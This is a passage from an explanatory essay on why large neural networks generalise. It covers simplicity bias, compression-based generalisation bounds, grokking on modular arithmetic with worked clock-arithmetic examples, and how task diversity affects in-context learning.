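A small example shows how much the penalty matters. Suppose the data consists of three points, (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line y = x passes through all of them, and so do the curves y = x³ and y = x¹⁴⁹. Their penalties are 2, 8 and about 7 × 10⁴⁴. The exact fit with the lowest penalty is a blend, roughly 0.75x + 0.19x³ + 0.05x⁵ + …, with a penalty of 1.5. At x = 0.5 it gives 0.40, fairly close to the line's 0.5, and adding more data points from the line would bring it closer.

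Now suppose the penalty is the same for every coefficient. The exact fit with the smallest penalty then gives equal weight to all 75 odd powers, and its value at x = 0.5 is 0.009. The curve stays close to zero for most of the way and rises steeply just before the training point at x = 1. Both polynomials have 151 coefficients and fit the data perfectly, but only the first resembles the line.

According to Wilson, this difference explains why a standard 2006 textbook wrongly concluded that polynomials of intermediate order are best. The textbook assumed the same penalty for all orders. With a penalty that grows with the order, there is no need to limit the order. In his tests, a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty matched or outperformed both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one, on training sets of 10 to 100 points and on problems of varying complexity.

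The 150th-order polynomial can also fit pure noise by using its heavily penalised high-order terms, so even a very simple model behaves like the Inception network. Wilson also uses a Gaussian process to reproduce the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels. A Gaussian process is a statistical method equivalent to a weighted sum of infinitely many fixed functions. If infinitely many coefficients don't prevent generalisation, a large finite number shouldn't be expected to either, as long as the preference among solutions is right. He concludes that explaining generalisation in large networks never required new theory.

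The preference can produce something close to an abstract rule. Convolutional networks, an older design for images, apply the same weights to every part of a picture, which builds in the principle that an object's position shouldn't change what it is. Transformers for images have no such constraint, yet Wilson reports that Gruver and colleagues (2023) found trained transformers that followed the principle more closely than convolutional networks did. He suggests that networks learn such symmetries because a symmetry compresses the data.

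The polynomial is only an analogy, because its loss includes an explicit penalty. The Inception network generalised without one, so a similar tendency towards simpler rules in a neural network must come from something else.

### A guarantee that ignores the parameter count

Wilson supports the analogy with a theorem from the 1980s, the countable-hypothesis bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

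R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

for every function h that the learner might choose. The symbols mean the following:

- h is a function, in practice the one that the trained network computes.
- R(h) is its expected error on new examples from the same source.
- R̂(h) is its average error on the n training examples.
- Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible error on one example, which is 1 if each answer simply counts as right or wrong.
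- P(h) is a weight given to h before anyone sees the data. The weights of all functions together add up to at most 1.
- δ is the chance one accepts that the guarantee fails.

The proof starts with a single function fixed in advance. The chance that its true error exceeds its training error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²). We then choose a separate t for each function h so that this bound equals P(h)δ. Since the weights P(h) add up to at most 1, the chance that at least one function exceeds its own limit is at most δ. The limit therefore also holds for the function that training picks, even though that choice depends on the data. Solving for t gives the square root in the formula.

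To connect this with simplicity, one gives more weight to functions with short descriptions. If C is the number of bits in a compressed file from which a computer can reconstruct h, one can choose the weights so that

ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

Suppose a network has 1,000,000 training examples and makes no training errors, and we want 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05). If its solution compresses to 10,000 bits, the sum under the square root is about 6,950 and the bound is √(6,950 / 2,000,000) ≈ 0.06, so the network will probably get at most 6 percent of new examples wrong. The bound rises to 0.59 for a solution of 1,000,000 bits and 1.86 for one of 10,000,000 bits. The last bound is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

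The formula for the bound does not include parameter count. A network with a trillion parameters has the same bound as one with a thousand if both compress to the same file size. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) distinguishes the complexity of a model from that of the function it computes. A complex model can always compute a simple function, for instance when all its parameters are zero.

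The bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones, which the VC dimension can't do. A million random labels in ten classes contain 3.3 million bits, so any file that reproduces them has to be about that long. The bound is then 1.07, which gives no guarantee, as it should for random labels. But a long file doesn't prove that a network generalises badly, because a shorter one may exist that nobody has found.

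Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues (2022) used a bound of this kind to show, with at least 95 percent confidence, that one network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10. Language models are harder to bound because their loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a text depend on one another. According to Wilson, Lotfi and colleagues (2024) and Finzi and colleagues (2025) adapted the bounds to handle this and obtained informative guarantees for models with billions of parameters. Some of these guarantees become tighter as models grow.

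### Whether larger networks learn simpler functions

A guarantee can tighten as networks grow only if larger networks fit the data better or compress better. Wilson claims they do both, and says that trained networks with more parameters can take up less memory after compression than smaller ones. This doesn't contradict the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, which is a maximum. He also cites Goldblum and colleagues (2024), who found that larger language models tend to generate sequences with shorter descriptions.

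Another way to measure simplicity is to count how many parameters the data actually determines. The effective dimension is

N = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

where each λᵢ says how sharply the training loss curves in one direction of parameter space, and α is a cut-off. A direction with strong curvature counts as nearly 1, because moving the parameters that way would soon spoil the fit. A flat direction counts as nearly 0. With curvatures of 100, 10, 0.01 and 0.001 and α = 1, the sum is 1.91, so the data determines about two of the four. In experiments by Maddox and colleagues (2020), which Wilson describes, the effective dimension of image networks rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell as the networks became wider, along with the test error.

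In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) measured a related dimension, calculated from the number of directions that a network's internal activity occupies at each layer. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and widened most of the layers from 64 to 4,096 units. The parameter count grew from 6 million to 115 million, while the dimension fell from 64 million to 48 million. In the fifth layer, the activity occupied about 23 directions in the narrowest network and 22 in the widest, which had 64 times as many available. They also compared networks of 20 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10. The dimension rose from 8.8 million at 20 layers to 10 million at 32, then fell to 2.6 million at 110.

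These numbers are far larger than the number of training images, 60,000 for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10, so they aren't useful guarantees. Their downward trend is more interesting, but performance only partly matches it. In the deeper CIFAR-10 networks, the gap between training and test error shrank from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points, but for MNIST it was about 2 points in both the narrowest and the widest network. The measure also gives zero effective directions for most layers of the deepest CIFAR-10 network, though those layers must pass on some information, so its values clearly depend on the precision used for counting.

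Still, the results suggest how size could support the size argument's missing premise, that training will find a rule the network can represent. If larger networks are more strongly biased towards simple functions, then having more parameters makes this more likely.

### Where the preference comes from

One proposed explanation is that more parameter settings compute simple functions than complex ones. A function that depends on few parameters leaves the others free to take any value, so many settings compute it. If each parameter has 65,536 possible values, a function that fixes 100 parameters has 65,536⁹⁰⁰ times as many settings as one that fixes 1,000. Someone who drew settings at random and kept the first one that fitted the data would almost certainly get the simpler function.

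In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) credit Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) with early evidence that random parameters produce some functions much more often than others. Mingard and colleagues later analysed gradient descent as if it sampled from such a distribution of functions. On this view, gradient descent can find simple functions without favouring them, because most of the parameter settings that fit the data compute simple functions.

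Madhow and Wang prove a version of this for a learner that draws its parameters at random from all the settings that fit the data. Suppose the network has width W and depth D, and a much smaller network of width w and depth d would be enough to explain the data. Then the large network's error is, with high probability, at most about

w · d · W · D / n

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The reason is that a large network can contain the small one in very many ways. In each layer, one has to set the weights that lead into the w useful units, partly in order to shut out signals from the surplus units. The surplus units' own incoming weights can take almost any value. If w is 10 and W is 1,000, about one weight in a hundred matters.

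The theorem gives only limited support to the idea that bigger networks are better. Doubling the width W doubles the bound on the error, so a wider network needs more data for the same guarantee. A bound based on the VC dimension would roughly quadruple, because it grows with the total number of weights. The theorem doesn't conflict with the experiments, since the actual error can fall while its upper bound rises. The result also depends on the data, because it assumes that a small network can explain them.

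The most direct experimental support comes from training without gradients. Chiang and colleagues (2022), as Wilson reports, guessed parameter settings at random until they found one with a low training loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Geiping and colleagues (2021) trained large image networks by gradient descent on the entire dataset at every step, instead of on random samples, and lost little accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the guessing experiment because it still uses gradients. But random settings almost never fit many examples at once, so guessing becomes impractical as the training set grows, and nobody can repeat the test on a large language model.

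The rival view is that the preference for simpler rules comes from gradient descent. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms (2022)*, a survey, describes a widespread belief among researchers that the algorithm favours solutions that generalise. For linear models, the algorithm's preference can be proved. A model with two weights might have one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and correct output 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−95, 50). If both weights start at zero, every step of gradient descent moves them in proportion to the inputs 1 and 2, so training can only end at (1, 2), which has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit. The loss contains no term favouring small weights, so the preference comes entirely from the algorithm and its starting point.

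For deep networks the evidence is less clear. Li and Xu found that their measured dimension fell by orders of magnitude during training with stochastic gradient descent, after a short initial phase. They take this as a sign that the algorithm favours simple solutions, but the same fall would occur if most solutions were simple and training reached a typical one. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) reports that on small image tasks, training with smaller random samples led to flatter solutions and lowered test error by 1.6 percentage points. The study has a single author and a modest effect, and it compares variants of gradient descent with each other, not with random guessing.

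The random-guessing results seem to show that gradient descent isn't necessary for generalisation, at least on small problems. The linear proof shows that gradient descent can add a bias of its own, so both sources could contribute in large models. Wilson, who favours the first source, thinks that solutions in flat regions take up a growing share of parameter space as networks get larger. But he calls it an open question why larger networks appear to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

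### How far this explains abstract concepts in language models

Most of these experiments used networks that can fit every training example. Wilson notes that large language models are in many cases not overparameterised in this sense. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has only one parameter for every 39 training tokens. A small gap between training and test error is then much less puzzling. If a file with 3.6 bits per parameter could reproduce Llama 3.1 405B, the square-root term in the bound would be about 0.18 without any preference for simple functions. (The calculation treats the 15.6 trillion training tokens as independent, so it is only an illustration.)

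But a small gap means only that the model does about as well on new text as on its training text, and it may do badly on both. A model that can't store all of its training text may also still have room for everything in that text about one concept. The thousand lines of the vowel task would take up a tiny part of GPT-3's capacity. Much like the Inception network, the model could memorise its examples of that concept, so a preference for simple functions could determine what it learns.

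Even a strong preference of this kind wouldn't guarantee the right rule. The bounds apply only when new examples come from the same source as the training examples. In the vowel task, the rival rule "turn every *a* in the second word into *u*" has a short description, and it makes no training errors as long as the training lines contain no extra "a". The bound correctly implies that this rule will do well on more lines of this kind. But it doesn't cover surface forms missing from the training data, and the rule fails on every line with an extra "a".

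Sterkenburg and colleagues raise the more basic objection that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual function with generalisation. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle. The countable-hypothesis bound is not such a theorem, because it allows any weights fixed in advance. If someone gave a weight of 1/2 to a particular table of arbitrary answers, and the table then fitted a million examples perfectly, its bound would be 0.001, which is better than the 0.06 for the 10,000-bit rule.

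The bound works because few functions can have a high weight. There are fewer than 2¹⁰'⁰⁰¹ files of up to 10,000 bits, but about 2³'³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ways to label a million examples in ten classes, so one of these files is extremely unlikely to fit labels that have no pattern. That makes a short solution trustworthy once training has found it. The bound doesn't show that the data has a short solution, because that depends on the world the data comes from. For this, Wilson relies on evidence from Goldblum and colleagues that real-world data tends to be compressible, which is plausible for language but is an additional empirical claim.

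Which rule is shorter, and so counts as simpler, also depends on the language it is written in. For the five-letter words in the vowel task, the vowel rule in Python is `w[:2]+'u'+w[3:]`, which has 15 characters, while the rival rule is `w.replace('a','u')`, which has 18. In sed, a language for editing text, the vowel rule is `s/./u/3`, which has seven characters, while the rival is `y/a/u/`, which has six. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that no fact about which functions are simple is independent of the encoding.

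Wilson answers that a translator between two programming languages takes up at most a few kilobytes, which is negligible next to terabytes of training data. This is a good answer for the description of a whole model, but it is less helpful for a single concept, since one kilobyte is 8,000 bits and the two vowel rules differ by a few characters. For a neural network, the relevant "language" is its design and training method, and functions that are short in this language may look odd to people, as does the method that small networks use for modular addition. If a network's simplest function matches the human concept on the training data but differs from it elsewhere, a preference for simplicity may lead training away from the concept.

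## How training moves from stored answers to a general rule

A network that ends up with a general rule may have begun by storing answers. Researchers have watched small networks make this shift within a single training run while learning arithmetic. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed generalisation in *Grokking* (2022), which gave it its name.

They trained a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 parameters on tables of operations with the numbers 0 to 96. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4, and the equations were the only source of such relations. The best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number whose product with y is x. (So 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves 1.)

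The network trained on half of the equations and got almost all of them right after fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Storing the training half takes about 31,000 bits, or some 8,500 parameters at 3.6 bits each. The network had nearly fifty times that many parameters, but it still learned to solve equations it had never trained on.

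A delay this long is unusual even for such tasks. Power and colleagues chose this run's settings to show how late generalisation can begin. With more training data, the two accuracies rose almost together. The delay grew quickly as the training data shrank. When the network trained on 25 to 30 percent of the entries in a table of ways to combine reorderings of five objects, removing another 1 percent lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent.

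In the same study, a network of this kind never generalised on the operation x³ + xy² + y within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when it trained on 95 percent of the table. The complete table would fit into about 17,000 parameters, so the network's 400,000 could represent the function correctly everywhere. Training didn't find a setting that does, though longer training might have.

### The rule for modular addition

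In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the rule such a network learns for addition modulo 113. Their main network was a one-layer transformer with roughly 230,000 parameters, judging by its dimensions. That is about thirty times as many as it needed to store its training data, which was 30 percent of all the sums. It fitted those sums quickly and generalised after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

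The network represents each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds by rotating. For a frequency k, with w = 2πk/113, the calculation is as follows.

1. The first set of parameters turns the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same for b.
2. The middle of the network multiplies these coordinates and combines them into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

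   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, the last set of parameters computes a score, cos(w(a+b−c)), from the coordinates of a+b and those of c. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.
4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies.

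A modulus of 7 is small enough to work through by hand. For example, 5 + 4 is 9, which is 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Their coordinates are (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22 for the cosine of the sum and 0.97 for its sine. That point lies at 102.9 degrees, two sevenths of a turn, which is the position of 2. There is no need to subtract 7, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point.

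The scores for the seven possible answers are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Each frequency alone ranks the right answer first, but only narrowly. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores widens the gap. The margin at a single frequency is much smaller with 113 numbers, where the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number one above it scores about −2.

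The evidence that the network computes this is unusually strong. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's activity, its accuracy fell to chance, whereas removing the other 95 percent of frequencies slightly improved it. They also replaced the network's output with a weighted sum of the five cosine scores, which lowered the loss on unseen sums.

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings changes which version of this circuit a network learns and how many frequencies it uses.

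The method carries over to multiplication. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, which gives 3⁵ = 5. This is correct because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Multiplying these numbers modulo 7 is therefore the same as adding modulo 6 with the numbers renamed, and the two tasks are identical for a network that receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that trained transformers multiply by adding exponents in this way. Earlier analyses had found no clear pattern because they arranged the numbers in their ordinary order instead of by exponent.

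### What happens before the jump

The rule forms gradually in these runs, even though test accuracy rises suddenly. Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss with only the five key frequencies left in and the loss with those five taken out. Both changed smoothly well before test accuracy rose. They distinguish three phases, in which the network first memorises the training sums, then builds the circuit while the stored answers are still in place, and finally loses the stored answers. Test accuracy jumps in the last phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the stored answers act as noise on unseen sums and obscure the rule the network has already learned until they fade.

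Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which a network's complexity falls just as it generalises. They infer that the network has found a more compact representation that lets it discard the memorised examples. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, a preprint by a single researcher, found that in some designs most of the simplification comes after generalisation, while in others most of it comes before. Truong measured the effective rank of the parameters that encode the numbers, which is roughly how many independent directions they use. In one network the effective rank was about 48 when the network generalised and fell to about 12 only after much longer training. The lag was typically 10,000 steps or more. In one transformer, 87 percent of the fall came before generalisation, but only 25 percent did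 once Truong added layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network.

### Why weight decay can favour the rule

Something has to remove the stored answers, since they fit the training data perfectly and the loss gives no reason to give them up. In the runs of Nanda and colleagues, that something was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

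Here λ is the strength of the decay. With their settings, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the decay shrinks each parameter by 0.1 percent per step. A parameter would halve in about 700 steps if the loss did nothing to counter this. Without any such pressure toward smaller parameters, their networks didn't grok.

Varma, Shah and colleagues turn this into a theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by raising the score of the right answer further above the others. That takes larger parameters, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. A circuit is efficient if it produces a large gap in scores with small parameters. Each answer stored in a table adds to the total size of the parameters, so the table gets less efficient as the training set grows, while the rule needs parameters of the same total size however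 many examples there are.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the rule needs 100 units of squared parameter size to reach a given gap, and the table needs 0.05 units per example. With 1,000 examples the table needs only 50 units, so weight decay pushes the network towards it, but with 4,000 the table needs 200 and weight decay pushes the network towards the rule. The two need the same amount at 2,000 examples, and stronger weight decay doesn't move that point, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor. The network still learns the table first, because the table is faster to learn.

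Varma and colleagues confirmed four of the theory's previously untested predictions in one-layer transformers. The table became less efficient as the dataset grew, while the rule's efficiency stayed the same. A network that had already grokked lost the rule if it continued training on too few examples, and this change happened abruptly around a critical dataset size. How much accuracy it kept didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. Near the critical size, some networks generalised late and only partly.

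Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though, because the million-step run of Power and colleagues had none. Nanda and colleagues mention a proposal that instabilities in the training algorithm may have the same effect. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, offer a more general explanation based on the overall size of the parameters. Training loss is low at any size above some minimum, but loss on new data is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with overly large parameters therefore soon fits its training data but takes a long time to drift into that range. They used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression and Gaussian processes. They suggest it may occur wherever both error and complexity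 guide the search for a solution.

In all these accounts, whether a model learns a table of stored answers or a general rule depends on the amount of data and how large the parameter values have to be, not on the number of parameters.

### Larger models memorise sooner

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the hypothesis that a network memorises first whenever it has the capacity to, and generalises at once only when it doesn't. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on half of the table for division modulo each of ten primes between 97 and 139. They varied the parameter count by changing the width of the layers, and trained ten models from different random starting points for each combination of width and prime.

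They compared generalisation time, the number of epochs until a model gets 99 percent of unseen divisions right, with memorisation time. Memorisation time is harder to measure because a model that trains on real divisions may be learning the rule at the same time, so they used a separate dataset with random inputs and labels. This dataset contained as many bits of information as the answers to the real training equations, and they counted the epochs until a model got 99 percent of it right. They called grokking consistent at a given size only if all ten models fitted the training equations before generalising.

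Having enough parameters to memorise the training data did not guarantee a delay before a model generalised. For the prime 107, the training half contains about 38,000 bits. Each parameter in this design stored only 0.785 bits, so 49,000 parameters should be enough to memorise it. Yet at least one of the ten models with 137,000 parameters generalised without any delay. At 145,000 parameters, every model showed a delay, though the shortest was a single epoch.

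Their explanation is a race. Both times get shorter as models grow, but memorisation time at first falls much faster. They fitted these formulas to the measurements:

T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11)

T_mem = 2.94 · e^(15.5 f)

where p is the prime, P the parameter count and f the fraction of the model's capacity that the training answers would fill. For p = 113 the formulas give roughly the following times.

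| Parameters | Epochs to generalise | Epochs to memorise random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 210 | 2,800 |
| 250,000 | 96 | 90 |
| 500,000 | 45 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 21 | 7 |

(The last two memorisation times are extrapolated beyond the range of the fit.) Small models generalise at once because filling most of their capacity with arbitrary answers takes a very long time, and they learn the rule first. Larger models need only a small part of their capacity for the same answers and memorise them quickly.

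Across the ten primes, the size at which the two times cross predicted the order in which consistent grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.99, although it began at sizes about a third smaller than the crossing. The correlation is limited evidence because Song and Ye took both the generalisation time and the delay from the same accuracy curves. The crossing also depends on how accuracy is measured. Song and Ye scored training accuracy with dropout on, which switches off some of the network's signals at random, and test accuracy with dropout off. Scoring the random-label runs without dropout at the end of each epoch made memorisation look two to fourteen times faster, so some of the "immediate" generalisation might look delayed if scored differently.

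### The critical prime and what lies beyond it

According to the formulas, memorisation time levels off at about three epochs as models grow, while generalisation time keeps falling, so extremely large models should again generalise before they memorise. Consistent grokking should therefore occur only between a lower and an upper model size. This range narrows as the prime gets larger, because the additional equations slow memorisation and slightly speed up generalisation. For small primes, the two times are equal at two model sizes. Above a critical value, which Song and Ye estimate at about 168 (95 percent interval 149 to 193), they are never equal. The range closes at around 1.8 million parameters.

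They then trained models on larger primes. At 197 and at 199, none of the sizes they tried, from about 100,000 to 10 million parameters, produced a delay in all ten models. Of the 190 models for the prime 199, 187 still generalised: 157 reached 98 percent on unseen divisions no later than they fitted the training equations, and 30 did so after a delay. The other three runs were unresolved. Most of the runs therefore no longer had a stage in which the model had stored the answers but not yet found the rule.

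The boundary wasn't exactly 168, since consistent grokking still occurred at five combinations of size and prime above it, the highest at 191. A related test supported the general account. If the race explains the result, less training data should make memorisation easier and bring the delay back. At the prime 197, the delay returned in models of about 760,000 parameters when the training share was cut from 50 to 40 percent, and at 25 percent it began at about 107,000 parameters.

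In these experiments, increasing the parameter count made models both memorise the answers and learn the rule sooner. It also changed which happened first, but nearly all models large enough to learn the task at all eventually learned the rule.

### When more layers make the rule less likely

In arithmetic, a model can store a table of answers instead of learning the rule. In language, there may also be a second rule that fits the training examples equally well. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied such a case in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, where a model turns statements into questions. Changing "The dog can swim" to "Can the dog swim?" fits two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The dog that has barked can swim". The first gives the ungrammatical "Has the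 dog that barked can swim?", while the second gives "Can the dog that has barked swim?" The second rule is more abstract because it depends on the structure of the sentence rather than the order of its words.

Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, ten of each, for 300,000 steps on 100,000 examples that fit both rules. They tested the models on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. The models generalised long after their accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence had levelled off. At the point where earlier researchers had stopped training and concluded that ordinary transformers fail at this task, average accuracy on the test sentences was below 40 percent. By the end of training, it had risen to nearly 90 percent.

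The share of models that learned the structural rule rose with the number of layers, then fell. Most models of intermediate depth succeeded, while the shallowest and the deepest rarely or never did. A second task, choosing the right form of a verb, gave the same pattern. Each layer adds parameters, so here more parameters eventually made models less likely to learn the abstract rule. However, the study varied depth but not width, and it trained every model for the same number of steps, so the deepest models may have needed longer training, and wider models might have done better.

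The overall size of the parameter values grew during training in every model, whether or not the model generalised, so it doesn't explain the result either, although the work on arithmetic might suggest that it would. A better predictor was how closely a model's internal calculation resembled a tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into sentences. Models of the best depth had the most tree-like calculations.

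### An exact theory of how concepts line up

All of this evidence comes from experiments, but Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solved a simple case mathematically in *How are linear representations learned?*. Their networks process objects that are square or round and red or blue. Subtracting a network's average representation of red circles from its average representation of red squares gives a direction, and doing the same for blue objects gives another. If the network represents shape independently of colour, the two directions are parallel. Yang and colleagues define abstraction, α, as the cosine of the angle between them. When α = 1, a shape detector built from red objects alone should also work on blue ones.

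Two parts of the representation determine α. One separates squares from circles whatever their colour. The other separates red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares, and so makes shape look different in each colour. If ν is the strength of the second part divided by that of the first, then

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, they derive the value that α approaches at the end of training:

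α_final = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x is the ratio in the inputs and ν_y the ratio in the target outputs. If ν_x is 0.25 and ν_y is 0.04, the inputs start with an abstraction of 0.60 and the network ends at 0.82. With perfectly clean targets (ν_y = 0), it reaches 1 however mixed the inputs are. The number of units in the hidden layer doesn't occur in the formula.

The number of layers does affect the network's final abstraction. In the same example, going from one hidden layer to nine raises it from 0.82 to 0.91, but no depth takes it above 0.92, the abstraction of the targets. If the targets are less abstract than the inputs, extra layers lower it. The size of the starting parameters affects how abstraction changes during training. A network that starts with very small parameters can come close to perfect abstraction and stay there for a long time before it settles at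 its final value.

Yang and colleagues extend part of the theory to infinitely wide networks with nonlinear units. When the units use max(0, ·), error-free targets no longer guarantee that the two shape directions align. If the colour-dependent part dominates the inputs strongly enough, they point in opposite directions. This is perhaps the clearest counterexample to the size argument, since no finite model has more parameters.

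The theory makes strong assumptions, including a symmetrical dataset and an output layer that is always at its optimum. Small image networks that violate these assumptions still followed its main predictions about depth and starting parameters. Yang and colleagues also tested the prediction that nonlinear steps weaken abstraction, using Gemma 4, an open language model. They removed one such step and measured abstraction for 18 concepts that relate words in two languages, such as "man" and "hombre". Abstraction rose for all 18, though detectors for them became only about one percentage point more accurate on average. The theory also covers only one aspect of learning a concept, because its account of parallel directions for shape and colour doesn't extend to rules such as modular division.

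### From toy tasks to language models

Toy tasks show in full mechanical detail that gradient descent can arrive at a general rule nobody programmed, even when the network has enough capacity to store all the answers. They also show that capacity alone does not guarantee this, since the network that learned division never learned x³ + xy² + y.

Grokking experiments on arithmetic are a poor guide to how often language models move from stored answers to a general rule. An arithmetic network may see its training data thousands of times, whereas a language model sees most of its text once or a few times. A language model's data also covers many tasks, and the model has to store the exceptions to many rules of language even if it learns the rules. Song and Ye's largest models had about 32 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model has roughly 30,000 times as many. Beckmann and Queloz write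 that grokking makes it look "as if LLMs suddenly achieved a deeper grasp", but the best-understood cases are small transformers trained on a single task, so extending the idea to large language models is an analogy that needs separate evidence.

By Song and Ye's formula, a model with a million parameters finds the rule for division modulo 113 about ten times sooner than one with 125,000, though both learn it if they train for thousands of epochs. A similar difference could matter a great deal in language models, which developers train for a limited time on text where a concept may come up only rarely. Experiments on modular division can't establish whether larger language models also need fewer examples to learn a rule. If they do, a small model's training may end before it learns a rule that a larger model learns in time.

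## What the training data must contain

In several experiments that kept model size fixed and changed only the training data, models succeeded almost perfectly with one dataset and failed almost completely with another. If having enough parameters to represent a concept made learning it unsurprising, changing the data should have mattered little, as long as the data stayed consistent with the concept.

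### How many tasks a model needs to learn a general method

Shanahan's prompt "brink, brank -> brunk" calls for a mechanism that works out a pattern from the examples in front of it, an ability known as learning from context. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a numerical version. Each task is a hidden list w of eight numbers. A sequence consists of 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and

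y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The model has to predict each y from the pairs before it. The main model was a transformer with eight layers and, judging by its dimensions, about 1.6 million parameters. In the basic comparison, every training run used 128 million sequences, and only the number of different tasks they came from varied.

Two methods do well on the training data. One stores all the training tasks and averages them, giving most weight to those that fit the prompt. This method has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks but works badly on new ones. The other, ridge regression, calculates w from the examples and works for any task.

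The difference is easy to see with one number per task instead of eight. Suppose the training tasks are only w = −1 and w = 2, and the prompt contains the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2), which come from w = 1. The squared errors add up to 20 for −1 and 5 for 2. The weight of each task falls exponentially with this error, so the list method settles on 2 and predicts 6 for x = 3. Ridge regression, with the noise variance of 0.25 that the researchers used, gives

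w = Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25) = 5 / 5.25 ≈ 0.95

and predicts 2.9, close to the correct answer of 3.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the list method and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. The turning point lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below it, training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the model away from ridge regression, while above it, more sequences moved the model closer. So adding data without making it more varied can make a model generalise less.

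Above the threshold, the model learned the general method even though memorizing the list of training tasks would have given a lower training loss. Limited storage capacity is probably not the whole reason. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 22 bits for each of the 262,144 numbers that define 32,768 tasks, although comparing a prompt with every task on the list would also use parameters. Raventós and colleagues also compared the model with a blurred list, which simulates storing the tasks imprecisely, and the model did better on new tasks than even the best blurred list.

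Up to a point, models with more parameters needed more varied data before they learned the general method. A smaller transformer, with about an eighth as many parameters as the main model, switched to that method at between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making the small model wider or deeper raised this threshold, but widening the main model had no effect. It is unclear how far this applies to language, because nobody has a good way to count the tasks in a body of text.

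### Clusters and rare items

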